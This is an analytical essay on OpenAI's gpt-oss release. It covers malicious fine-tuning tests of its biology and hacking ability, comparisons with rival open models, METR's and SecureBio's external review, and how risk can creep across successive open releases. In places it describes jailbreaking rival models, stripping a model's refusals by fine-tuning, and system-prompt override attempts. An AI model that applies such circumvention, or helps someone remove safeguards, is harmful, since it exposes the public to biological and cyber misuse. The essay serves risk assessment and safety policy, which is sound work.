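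In this comparison, OpenAI gave its tuned gpt-oss extra biology training and a browser, which the rival models lacked. The researchers used jailbreaks to get past the rivals' refusals on the threat questions, so those scores mostly reflect what the models knew. But a real attacker could also fine-tune R1 or Kimi K2 and connect it to the web. The rivals' scores therefore understate what attackers could already do with open models, and the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI still found only a small addition, so its finding is more cautious than it first appears.

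Unequal treatment more easily explains gpt-oss's lead over R1-0528 in tacit knowledge than its lead in troubleshooting. Tuning raised gpt-oss by 7.7 points on tacit knowledge. If the same effort raised R1 by the same amount, R1 would score 76.4%, slightly above the tuned gpt-oss. Equal gains on the other tests would still leave R1 behind, with 25.5% against gpt-oss's 28.2% on ProtocolQA, where tuning added only 1.7 points, and 21.1% against 25.7% on TroubleshootingBench. This calculation is rough, because R1 might gain more or less than gpt-oss did.

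That remaining lead could matter, because a novice whose experiment has failed needs help working out why. But the tuned model still got about three in four questions wrong, and its 7.3-point lead over R1 amounts to only about four of the test's 52 questions.

OpenAI's statements about this comparison are not quite consistent. In the card's introduction, it says that an existing open model nearly matched the tuned gpt-oss on most tests. Later in the card, and in the paper, it makes this claim about gpt-oss without the tuning. The second claim is easier to meet because the untuned model scored lower on every test. The first claim is the one relevant to misuse, since an attacker can tune the model, but the paper's scores support it less well. They show a close match on tacit knowledge and the threat questions, a modest gap on ProtocolQA and a larger one on TroubleshootingBench.

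### How the answer depends on the date

When OpenAI began the assessment, it treated R1-0528 as the main open rival. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out partway through, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. In the model card, OpenAI says these two models were so capable that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, had finished its outside evaluation by then. It used four sets of questions covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology and very specialized knowledge. On average, the tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with a browser. To test R1 with a browser, the researchers used Perplexity's Deep Research, which appeared to be based on R1.

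SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and had people probe the models by hand. Across the whole set of tests, the card describes the tuned gpt-oss as generally better than R1-0528 but less reliable and thorough than o3. OpenAI cautions that the browsing software used for R1 added some uncertainty.

In four external tests by SecureBio, gpt-oss did better overall than R1, the only other open model SecureBio tested. OpenAI did not repeat those tests with the newer Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, so the evidence that these models had caught up with gpt-oss comes from OpenAI's own tests.

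The next table uses the paper's scores to show what the two newcomers changed. It gives the tuned gpt-oss's lead in percentage points, first over R1-0528 and then over the best of the three rivals on each test. A negative number means gpt-oss was behind.

| Test | Lead over R1-0528 | Lead over the best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Threat questions | −2.9 | −5.3 |
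| ProtocolQA | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Kimi K2 removed most of gpt-oss's lead on tacit knowledge, and Qwen 3 was further ahead of gpt-oss on the threat questions, where R1 had already been slightly better. Neither reduced gpt-oss's lead on the two tests about failed experiments, because R1 was still the best rival there. For the near-final version in the paper, the newer models are therefore a weaker reason to think the advance was small than the card suggests. Stronger reasons are that nobody had tuned the rivals and that gpt-oss remained far below experts at troubleshooting.

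Still, the release date affects the answer. If OpenAI had released the same weights a few weeks earlier, before Kimi K2 came out, gpt-oss would have led the main open rival by seven points on tacit knowledge, with SecureBio's results pointing the same way. It would then have been harder to say that the release did not significantly advance open models in biology, even though gpt-oss itself would have been equally dangerous.

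The comparison is still meaningful. In Commey's model, a release adds capability only until the attacker would have had a substitute anyway. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few weeks before Kimi K2 came out, attackers would have had better help with tacit knowledge only for those weeks. The harm could be small, but a developer who releases first has to guess when a substitute will arrive. Two substitutes had already appeared before gpt-oss, so OpenAI didn't have to guess.

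The later comparison also can't establish that the rival models were safe to release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this by asking developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of small advances could eventually bring open models to the High threshold.

### What similar scores leave out

Wallace and colleagues say they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk. They acknowledge that models with similar scores could differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to run or fine-tune.

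gpt-oss is unusually easy to run for its ability. An attacker could run gpt-oss-120b at full speed on one 80-gigabyte chip, while the full R1, with nearly six times as many parameters, would need several. The difference hardly matters to a well-funded group. But for someone who couldn't afford to run R1 privately, gpt-oss could be a real improvement even if the two models gave equally good answers. That person could instead use R1 through a hosting service, but the service might have a filter or keep logs.

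The same problem arises with gpt-oss-20b, which can run on many personal computers. The researchers tuned only the larger model because it was more capable. That is a sensible way to test for High capability, since the smaller model should be less dangerous. But they didn't compare gpt-oss-20b with other models of its size, so they didn't establish what it added for someone with only an ordinary computer.

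Without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the short factual questions on one test, and gpt-oss-20b to 91%. A novice who can't recognize false statements would find such a model less useful than its best scores suggest, although it makes fewer errors with a browser.

The researchers say their attack may have been too weak because their specialist data was limited, their tools were fairly simple, and they did not try combining gpt-oss with other models. These limitations matter most for the first question, because a better attack might bring the model closer to High. They matter less for the second, since many of the improvements would also help an attacker who started with R1 or Kimi K2.

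### Hacking tests

OpenAI's second question covered only biology. For hacking, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3 but not with other open-weight models. They reasoned that even OpenAI's most capable released models were well below the High capability level in cybersecurity, so a model weaker than o3 would be too. This reasoning addresses absolute capability but doesn't show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the open models attackers already had.

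The first test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a flaw in a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. In the paper, extra training slightly improved the near-final model's score on professional-level challenges, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Every version scored below o3. In the model card, the version tuned for hacking scored three percentage points below o3 on the same type of challenge.

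The second test used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model had to carry out a whole operation. One required it to move between the machines of an online shop and exploit several weaknesses in turn. Both the paper and the card report that every model failed all five without hints. According to the paper, models had some success when given a rough plan, but according to the card, no model solved any scenario even then. OpenAI had no scores from human experts, but expected a professional to solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

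Malicious fine-tuning helped less with hacking than with biology. The original model had not refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after the researchers trained the model to solve these tasks with a browser, it didn't try to use the browser in 74% of its attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, and training on hacking exercises did little to correct them.

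The researchers estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of the professional set with 367 attempts at each challenge. They thought this might be practical for someone with plenty of computing power who was searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine. They expected the number of attempts to deter anyone trying to attack a live system unnoticed.

That last point relies on a societal defense, because repeated attempts are risky for an attacker only if somebody monitors the system and responds. A large bank probably does both, but a small clinic may not. The researchers didn't estimate how many targets would notice hundreds of attempts.

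These results are also specific to 2025, before agents became much better at long tasks. In the 2026 penetration test described earlier, an open-weight model in a capable agent program gave people a large advantage. OpenAI tried somewhat better agent software with gpt-oss and gained at most four percentage points, but acknowledged that more elaborate systems might do better.

### Safeguards OpenAI left to deployers

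OpenAI called its document a model card instead of a system card because other people would build the systems around gpt-oss. It told developers and businesses that in some contexts they would need "extra safeguards" to match the protections in OpenAI's own products, and that they would make their own decisions about safety.

OpenAI did not train gpt-oss to keep harmful content out of its chain of thought, because such training can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. This leaves deployers a more reliable record to monitor. But the reasoning can contain material that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so the company warned developers not to show it to users without filtering or summarizing it first.

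OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to put the host's system message above the application developer's instructions, and both above the user's, but the training worked less well than in o4-mini. In a test where users tried to make the model say a phrase that the system message had forbidden, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini, according to the original version of the card. OpenAI warned that system messages might therefore be less effective at preventing jailbreaks in gpt-oss.

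The models did better against known jailbreaks. In each of four categories of harmful request, gpt-oss-120b avoided an unsafe answer at least 97.9% of the time, about the same as o4-mini. Like Qwen's results in DeepSeek's tests, these results suggest that a developer can publish weights without making the released model as easy to jailbreak as R1. This resistance protects people who use gpt-oss as OpenAI trained it, but it doesn't protect against anyone who removes the refusals.

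Almost three months later, OpenAI released two open-weight models that hosts could use as filters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), a host supplies a written policy and the model labels content according to it. That gives hosts more freedom than a filter with fixed categories. But on a strict test that required correct labels under several policies at once, OpenAI found that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller 43.6%. In its own products, OpenAI first uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content such a model should examine. A host that wanted to save computing power would have to build a similar first stage.

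OpenAI gave no figures on how many deployers would add safeguards. Its conclusions about severe misuse don't depend on that number, because the researchers tested versions without refusals or filters. Unlike Meta's results for Llama Guard, OpenAI's conclusions about High capability are meant to cover private copies too. Deployers' choices matter mainly for more ordinary harms, such as an application that shows its users unsafe content or fails to follow its operator's rules.

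### Where societal defenses enter

The researchers measured capability. They did not estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how many attacks existing defenses would stop, and the number of additional successful attacks depends on both.

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and significantly upset the balance between attackers and defenders. But they tested only the attacker's side and did not examine whether gpt-oss would help defenders find flaws, or how quickly defenders could fix them.

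Leaving out defenses matters less if a release adds almost no capability, because a very small increase usually leads to little harm. That is a reasonable argument for gpt-oss, given its weak troubleshooting and the rival models already available. But the researchers later stated their conclusion more broadly. The August 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, says that the results led the researchers to believe "the net new harm" would be limited. That prediction also depends on attackers' intentions and society's defenses, which they had not measured.

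The researchers expect defenses to matter much more for future models. If progress continues at a similar pace, they write, even small open-weight models may reach High capability. A developer could then no longer argue that an altered model would be too weak to do serious damage. They call for ways to prevent people from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, and for broader investment in technologies that help society withstand biological and cyber threats. They do not say who should pay for these technologies, or how much protection society would need before a developer could safely publish a model with High capability.

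## What the outside reviewers of gpt-oss examined

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticize its malicious fine-tuning: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. Their main job was to judge whether OpenAI was trying hard enough to make the model dangerous. OpenAI itself decided whether gpt-oss was below the High level and whether to publish the weights.

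### What the reviewers saw

According to the model card, OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, with unpublished details of its training data, methods and test software. It also held a one-hour question session with the researchers. METR adds that the materials included transcripts of tests on o4-mini, which the researchers had already fine-tuned as an attacker might.

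OpenAI then ran its experiments on gpt-oss, taking the recommendations into account. This order let the reviewers improve the experiments, which is harder to do after the results are known. But it also meant that the reviewers based their advice on a different model from the one OpenAI was about to release.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation had to propose additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. That deadline ruled out a large laboratory trial with novices, which can take months, even though whether a model has High capability in biology depends on how much it helps novices.

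The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group that OpenAI helped to found, classes methodological reviews as confirmatory assessments. In such reviews, outsiders examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions, but they don't apply independent methods. METR only reviewed OpenAI's work, while SecureBio also ran its own tests on gpt-oss and R1.

### What the review changed

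The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. METR made 17 recommendations and says OpenAI reported adopting 9. METR itself counts 8 as carried out and 1 as partly addressed. The table shows METR's count.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out | Marked urgent | Urgent and carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
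| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 (partly addressed) |

OpenAI followed most of METR's advice about attacking the model harder but added only a third of the tests METR suggested. In the model card, OpenAI explains why it declined three urgent recommendations but doesn't describe the other eight it declined, so readers can't judge what those would have added.

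METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, the one earlier biology test on which o3 had not beaten experts. A model's score on it could therefore decide whether OpenAI rated the model High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.

At METR's suggestion, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to find errors that o3 had inserted into biology procedures from the internet. The model still scored far below experts after practicing the skill it lacked, which made the result more convincing.

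OpenAI also lists the addition of TroubleshootingBench as a change. No model matched the experts on this test, which supported one of OpenAI's two main conclusions, that gpt-oss was below High. But gpt-oss also had its largest lead over other open models on this test, which weakened the other, that the release added little.

### The urgent recommendations OpenAI declined

None of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined appears among the six that METR marked urgent.

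One of the reviewers' suggestions was to use best-of-N sampling, in which a model makes several attempts and picks the best, on all the tests. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in part and expected little more from it. The hacking results support that reply, since none of the extra techniques OpenAI tried there gained more than four percentage points. The reply is less convincing for biology, where OpenAI tried only a related method, taking the most common answer, and reported it for only one test.

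Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying it provided a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. It considered broader changes to the criteria out of scope for this release. Keeping an imperfect test is reasonable if nothing better is available. But if a model must beat experts on ProtocolQA to count as High, keeping the test also makes that rating harder to reach.

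One outside reviewer of gpt-oss raised the risk of attackers using two models together. They could ask a strong closed model for help with steps that look innocent, then use an open model for the steps the closed one refuses. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to score a closed model's refusals as zero and then measure how much an open model could fill those gaps.

OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the proposed measurement would reveal little about real malicious tasks. The objection is fair, but it leaves the reviewer's question unanswered. That question matters for marginal risk because gpt-oss could help even an attacker who already has a better closed model. The added help might still be small, since R1 or Kimi K2 could provide much of the same help.

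### METR's account and the unpublished criteria

METR published its account of the review in October 2025. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR writes that this process led to one material edit but did not change its conclusions. METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability, and its description of OpenAI's response originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this passage because the company considers drafts confidential.

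METR deserves credit for disclosing the edit. But the missing passage concerned its main unresolved complaint, and readers can't tell whether the draft contained more about the criteria than the published paper.

The complaint is that OpenAI has not published which expert baselines a model must beat to count as High, or why. Without this information, outsiders can see the scores but can't easily check OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High. The tuned model beat experts on one or two of the four tests, depending on which baseline applies to tacit knowledge.

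gpt-oss was clearly below High capability if that required beating experts on every test, but if two tests were enough, whether it reached High would depend on the baseline chosen for tacit knowledge. OpenAI also describes its baselines inconsistently. The 54% baseline on ProtocolQA is the experts' consensus score in the model card but the 80th-percentile score in the paper.

OpenAI has given two replies. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues write that they do not make the final determination of the release's risk, which OpenAI makes through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and more. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise allows for judgment based on all the evidence. Allowing judgment makes sense because a fixed score can mislead when a test has flaws, as the earlier version of ProtocolQA did. But flexible criteria also make it easier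 for a company that wants to release a model to conclude that the model is safe enough.

METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published the paper. This time OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. A pre-registered threshold is fixed before the results are known, so the developer cannot move it afterward. But OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, how it had chosen them, or how it had registered them. METR therefore could not confirm that OpenAI had set them before the tests or that gpt-oss fell below them.

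The two replies are compatible if OpenAI treats its thresholds as one part of a wider judgment. An outsider checking that judgment would need both the thresholds and OpenAI's reasons for any departure from them. METR suggests developers could regularly update their thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them. This seems practical because a threshold can be as simple as a test score and needn't reveal how to make a weapon.

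### What the review left out

METR describes the scope of its review as "intentionally narrow". It concentrated on whether an attacker could train the model to reach High capability, which OpenAI also called the core safety question in a later account of its outside testing. METR did not assess everything gpt-oss could do or judge the merits of releasing the weights. SecureBio's tests provided some evidence about how gpt-oss compared with other open models, but METR did not focus on how OpenAI made that comparison.

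Even on the question of High capability, METR considered only attackers with the resources OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the new weights. An attacker could use those weights without being able to repeat the company's expensive work, so OpenAI's assumption about the attacker's budget is less reassuring than it seems.

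Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that OpenAI asked any reviewer about deployer safeguards or societal defenses. An earlier version of the guidelines did allow recommendations about measures to reduce the risk. METR made one such recommendation, which it considered low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. METR doesn't say what it was.

SecureBio may have come closest to testing a societal defense. Its evaluation included what OpenAI calls "agent-based fragment and screening challenges". The name suggests these tested whether a model could help someone get pieces of dangerous DNA past suppliers' checks, but OpenAI doesn't describe the tasks or report their results separately. Such a test would also measure the model's skill at evasion more than how well real suppliers screen orders.

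The reviewers didn't assess societal defenses. This doesn't undermine the finding about capability, but it matters more for Wallace and colleagues' later claim that the net new harm would be limited, because that claim depends partly on those defenses. SecureBio could have advised on biological defenses. It now follows written principles for its assessments, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and its description of independent assessment includes testing how well safeguards work.

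ICLR accepted the paper for its 2026 conference, so the method has also passed academic peer review. The acceptance came after OpenAI had released the weights, and it is not a judgment that the release was safe.

### How commentators judged the release

Commentators generally praised OpenAI's testing. Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who credited the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful feedback and publishing which recommendations it had adopted. Adler did not always understand OpenAI's reasons for declining the other recommendations. He also pointed out that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, had not kept the commitment, and had later removed it.

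David Manheim, another commentator Mowshowitz quotes, thought that OpenAI had acted as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar". He agreed with OpenAI about marginal risk, accepting that gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful to an attacker than the models other providers already offered without monitoring. But he thought those models could already enable bioterrorism.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, took a similar view in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, a post about OpenAI's biology tests. He found OpenAI's choice of reviewers reasonable and thought the tests indicated fairly strongly that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models in biology. But he thought the overall level of risk mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom. He didn't think the tests ruled out High capability, and he put the chance that gpt-oss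 met OpenAI's description of that level at about 25%, compared with 35% for o3, OpenAI's main reference model.

If Greenblatt is right about o3, scoring below o3 is weak evidence that a model is below High. He also noted that the reviewers' view of OpenAI's overall interpretation was unclear. They may have been satisfied with the tests and still doubted the conclusion. METR avoided judging the release in its later account, so that account doesn't settle the question.

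Greenblatt tentatively supported the release anyway. He guessed that it might cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but would save more lives in the long run by helping outside researchers study AI safety. He did not show how he reached the figure. His estimate is best read as illustrating that someone can accept a small marginal risk, expect substantial harm and still favor release.

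A few months earlier, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt had estimated that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He called the estimate very uncertain, partly because it depends on how many reasonably competent people would attempt an attack. He thought much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at that level of capability, but such defenses were not yet in place. He wanted developers who publish such models to at least filter virology out of the training data and campaign for better screening.

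People who replied to Greenblatt disagreed about what the test scores meant. One argued that gpt-oss was so heavily optimized for benchmarks and made so many factual errors that it posed almost no risk. Greenblatt found this plausible but noted that competing open models were probably optimized for benchmarks too. Another, who had laboratory experience, argued that written tests can't measure physical skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. The later laboratory trials support the second point, because large gains on test questions did not lead to similar gains in laboratory work.

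Mowshowitz was less convinced by the comparison with other open models. He thought OpenAI was right to check both a fixed limit and the advance over existing models, provided it would have withheld gpt-oss if either check had failed. He also accepted that matching a danger someone else has already created doesn't make matters much worse. But he saw a potentially substantial jump in one of the biology charts, and gpt-oss was far smaller and cheaper to run than Kimi K2. He worried that each developer could use the same argument to release a model slightly better than the last.

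He wrongly wrote that OpenAI had cited Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as comparable in cybersecurity too. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their only baseline for hacking.

His main objection was that other companies could train their own models on gpt-oss's answers and visible reasoning, and might work out some of OpenAI's training methods. He expected this to help Chinese developers catch up, and for that reason he called the release a huge mistake, even if the marginal risk of direct misuse was zero. OpenAI's tests couldn't address this objection because they measured only what an attacker could do with gpt-oss itself.

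## How each release changes the comparison for the next

Mowshowitz worried that each developer could use OpenAI's argument to release a model slightly better than the last. In a hypothetical case, models become dangerous when they score 50 on some test of harmful ability, and the best open-weight model scores 30. A release counts as marginal if it beats the best open model by no more than 5 points. If developers then release a series of models, each 3 points better than the one before, every release counts as marginal, but the seventh scores 51 and crosses the danger threshold.

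Each developer in the example can truthfully say that its model is only 3 points ahead of the baseline. But no assessment shows the total gain of 21 points, more than four times the allowance, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

Percentage increases compound, so scores rise faster. If each model were 10% better than the last, the sixth would score 53. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises stating increases in risk in absolute terms for a related reason: a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

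Real risk has no sharp threshold, and no single score measures it. No release would stand out as the seventh does in this example, so the problem would be harder to spot.

### Where the objection comes from

Wallace and colleagues raise the objection against their own method, warning that a series of open releases could reach the High or even Critical level in OpenAI's framework without any one release making a clear jump. At the Critical level, a model could create an entirely new route to severe harm.

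The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also says that, for open-weight models in general, small increases in risk can compound into a large total even if each looks acceptable. It cites *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, in which Alaga and Chen (2025) separate a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

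Meta's uplift studies of Llama 3.1 used a pre-AI baseline, web search, while OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open models. A model can give people only slightly more help than its rivals do and still give them far more than a search engine does.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already called it a "slippery slope" to judge open releases by comparison with earlier ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of the same problem, calling it "risk creep".

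This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some of the later works, including *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), rely on Alaga and Chen for the point. The argument is also a logical one, which proves that a moving baseline allows risk to build up unnoticed. Whether risk has built up depends on what open models can now do and how well people can defend against them.

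### When an equal model is already public

Developers can reasonably reply that withholding a model protects hardly anybody if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one, and that it deprives honest users of the benefits. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for a model that only offers capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example of how little one company's caution can achieve. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability. Anthropic used different tests to judge danger, so R1 may have been less useful for making a weapon. But if it was equally useful, Anthropic's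 safeguards would not have stopped anyone willing to use R1.

But this reply only justifies releasing a model that matches a public one, not one that improves on it. In the invented example, the developer of the seventh model can't say that an equal model is already public, because the best rival scores 48. Only the developer of an eighth model scoring 51 could say that. Scores can climb because the rule allows a 5-point gain with each release.

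A rule that allowed no gain at all would be hard to enforce. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so an assessor often can't tell a 3-point gain from none.

Even two models with identical scores may not be equal to an attacker. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for a second risky model to add no misuse:

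- attackers know about the first model;
- they can switch to it easily;
- they gain nothing from using the two together.

They find the first two questionable and the third unlikely. A would-be attacker may use the most famous model even if an obscure one would be more helpful. Removing the famous model's safeguards then helps that person, although in theory a better tool was already available.

Models with the same score can also differ in how much they cost to run. An attack on software may take hundreds of attempts, as OpenAI's hacking tests suggested, and halving the price of running a model doubles the attempts a fixed budget can buy. An assessor who compares only success rates will miss this. Ease of use matters too. For example, gpt-oss needs far less hardware than R1.

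Trust and adoption affect accidents more than attacks. A company that refuses to run a Chinese model may be willing to run an American one of the same quality, which then exposes its employees and customers to the model's mistakes for the first time. Williams and colleagues point out that harm from mistakes such as bad health advice grows with the number of users, so a new model can add harm even if a rival's advice is equally bad. More users also bring more benefit, which a comparison of risks leaves out.

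They think the reply is weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, adding a second model with an independent 1% chance raises the total to almost 2%, so the second developer can't excuse the risk it adds on the grounds that the first model already posed a similar one.

The reply also becomes awkward if every developer uses it, because two developers with equally dangerous models could each excuse themselves by citing the other. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

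The reply therefore applies best to a skilled attacker choosing between free models that cost about the same to run. It applies less well to a novice who uses whatever is familiar, and hardly at all to accidents.

### Three ways to stop the climb

A different rule could stop the series in the invented example. The table shows which release each rule would block first if one developer publishes all seven models, and if two developers take turns.

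| Rule for a new model | One developer | Two developers taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the best open model (the original rule) | none | none |
| Below an absolute ceiling of 50 | seventh | seventh |
| Within 5 points of the best open model at the start | second | second |
| Within 5 points of the best open model from anyone else | second | none |

An absolute ceiling limits the danger itself, but someone has to decide where to set it. Williams and colleagues explain that developers find absolute risk hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on whether they define acceptable risk in terms outsiders can verify, and every company scored below 25%. A ceiling also lets through the sixth model, which scores 48, so a small error in the test or the ceiling could be serious.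 And if one developer ignores the ceiling, the others have to keep withholding models that would add little risk.

Comparing each model with the tools available at a fixed past date keeps the total gain across releases visible. OpenAI does this for some purposes. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model reaches the second of three risk tiers for chemical and biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Later releases don't change that baseline, so they can't make a new model's help look smaller.

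The drawback of a fixed baseline is that, after enough progress, nearly every good model will exceed it, including models weaker than those people already have. The comparison then shows how much AI as a whole has added since 2021, but gives little information about the effect of one more release. Developers could compare their models with both the fixed baseline and the best existing open model. In the example, the seventh developer would report that its model is 3 points ahead of the best open model and 21 points ahead of where the series began.

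The last rule in the table excludes a developer's own earlier models from the baseline, so a company can't use its last release to excuse its next one. But two developers can defeat the rule by taking turns releasing models, since each can use the other's model as the baseline. Real releases are much closer to this case than to a series from one company. OpenAI and Meta both had several other companies' open models to compare theirs with.

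A ceiling is the best basis for deciding whether to release a model, because it is the only one of the three rules based on the level at which risk becomes dangerous. The fixed baseline is also useful as a public record of how quickly open models are approaching the ceiling. Alaga and Chen ask developers to say which baseline they use and to be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

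### What developers' own rules allow

Several companies' safety rules take rivals' releases into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as the framework came out.

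These constraints matter much less when the rival is an open-weight model rather than a closed one, because an attacker can remove whatever safeguards the model came with. OpenAI could drop most of its own protections and still be more protective than such a model.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The framework doesn't attach the same conditions to this factor, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

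OpenAI didn't need the clause for gpt-oss, which it judged to be below the High threshold. Instead, it used the comparison with open rivals as an additional test that the model had to pass. Comparing a model with its rivals can therefore make a developer more cautious if the comparison is added to a fixed limit, or less cautious if it is used to relax that limit.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 built the comparison with rival models into its definition of danger rather than putting it in a separate clause. A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this definition has the same flaw as the asbestos owners' defense. If two public models could each enable an attack, the attack doesn't depend on either one, so neither is critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied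 the definition in practice.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* kept the idea of what a model would "uniquely enable". In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), also from Meta, describes the new framework as significantly updated and more rigorous. Meta still compared its models with rivals under the new framework, as its case for releasing Muse Glimmer showed.

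Like OpenAI and Meta, other developers consider risk relative to competitors. Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to such risk, openly or by implication. Google DeepMind, for example, may protect a model's weights less strictly if similar models are publicly available with weaker security. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge each other's models accurately, since much of the necessary information is private. This is less of a problem with open-weight models, which anyone can test. But proper testing takes work, and OpenAI did not have the capacity to fine-tune gpt-oss's rivals.

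The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let developers consider open models when deciding how strictly to protect their own weights from theft. That is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing a model no better than one that is free to download. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether developers can use the same comparison to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

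The Code also has a provision on "similarly safe or safer models", which METR (2025) includes under risk assessment in a template for company frameworks. The provision eases some requirements, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is no riskier than a reference model. The reference model must itself be safe, so a developer can't qualify by matching a dangerous rival. OpenAI's clause and Meta's 2025 threshold compared a model with what was already available, whether or not that was safe.

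### How far open models had moved by late 2026

Open models improved quickly in the year after gpt-oss. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

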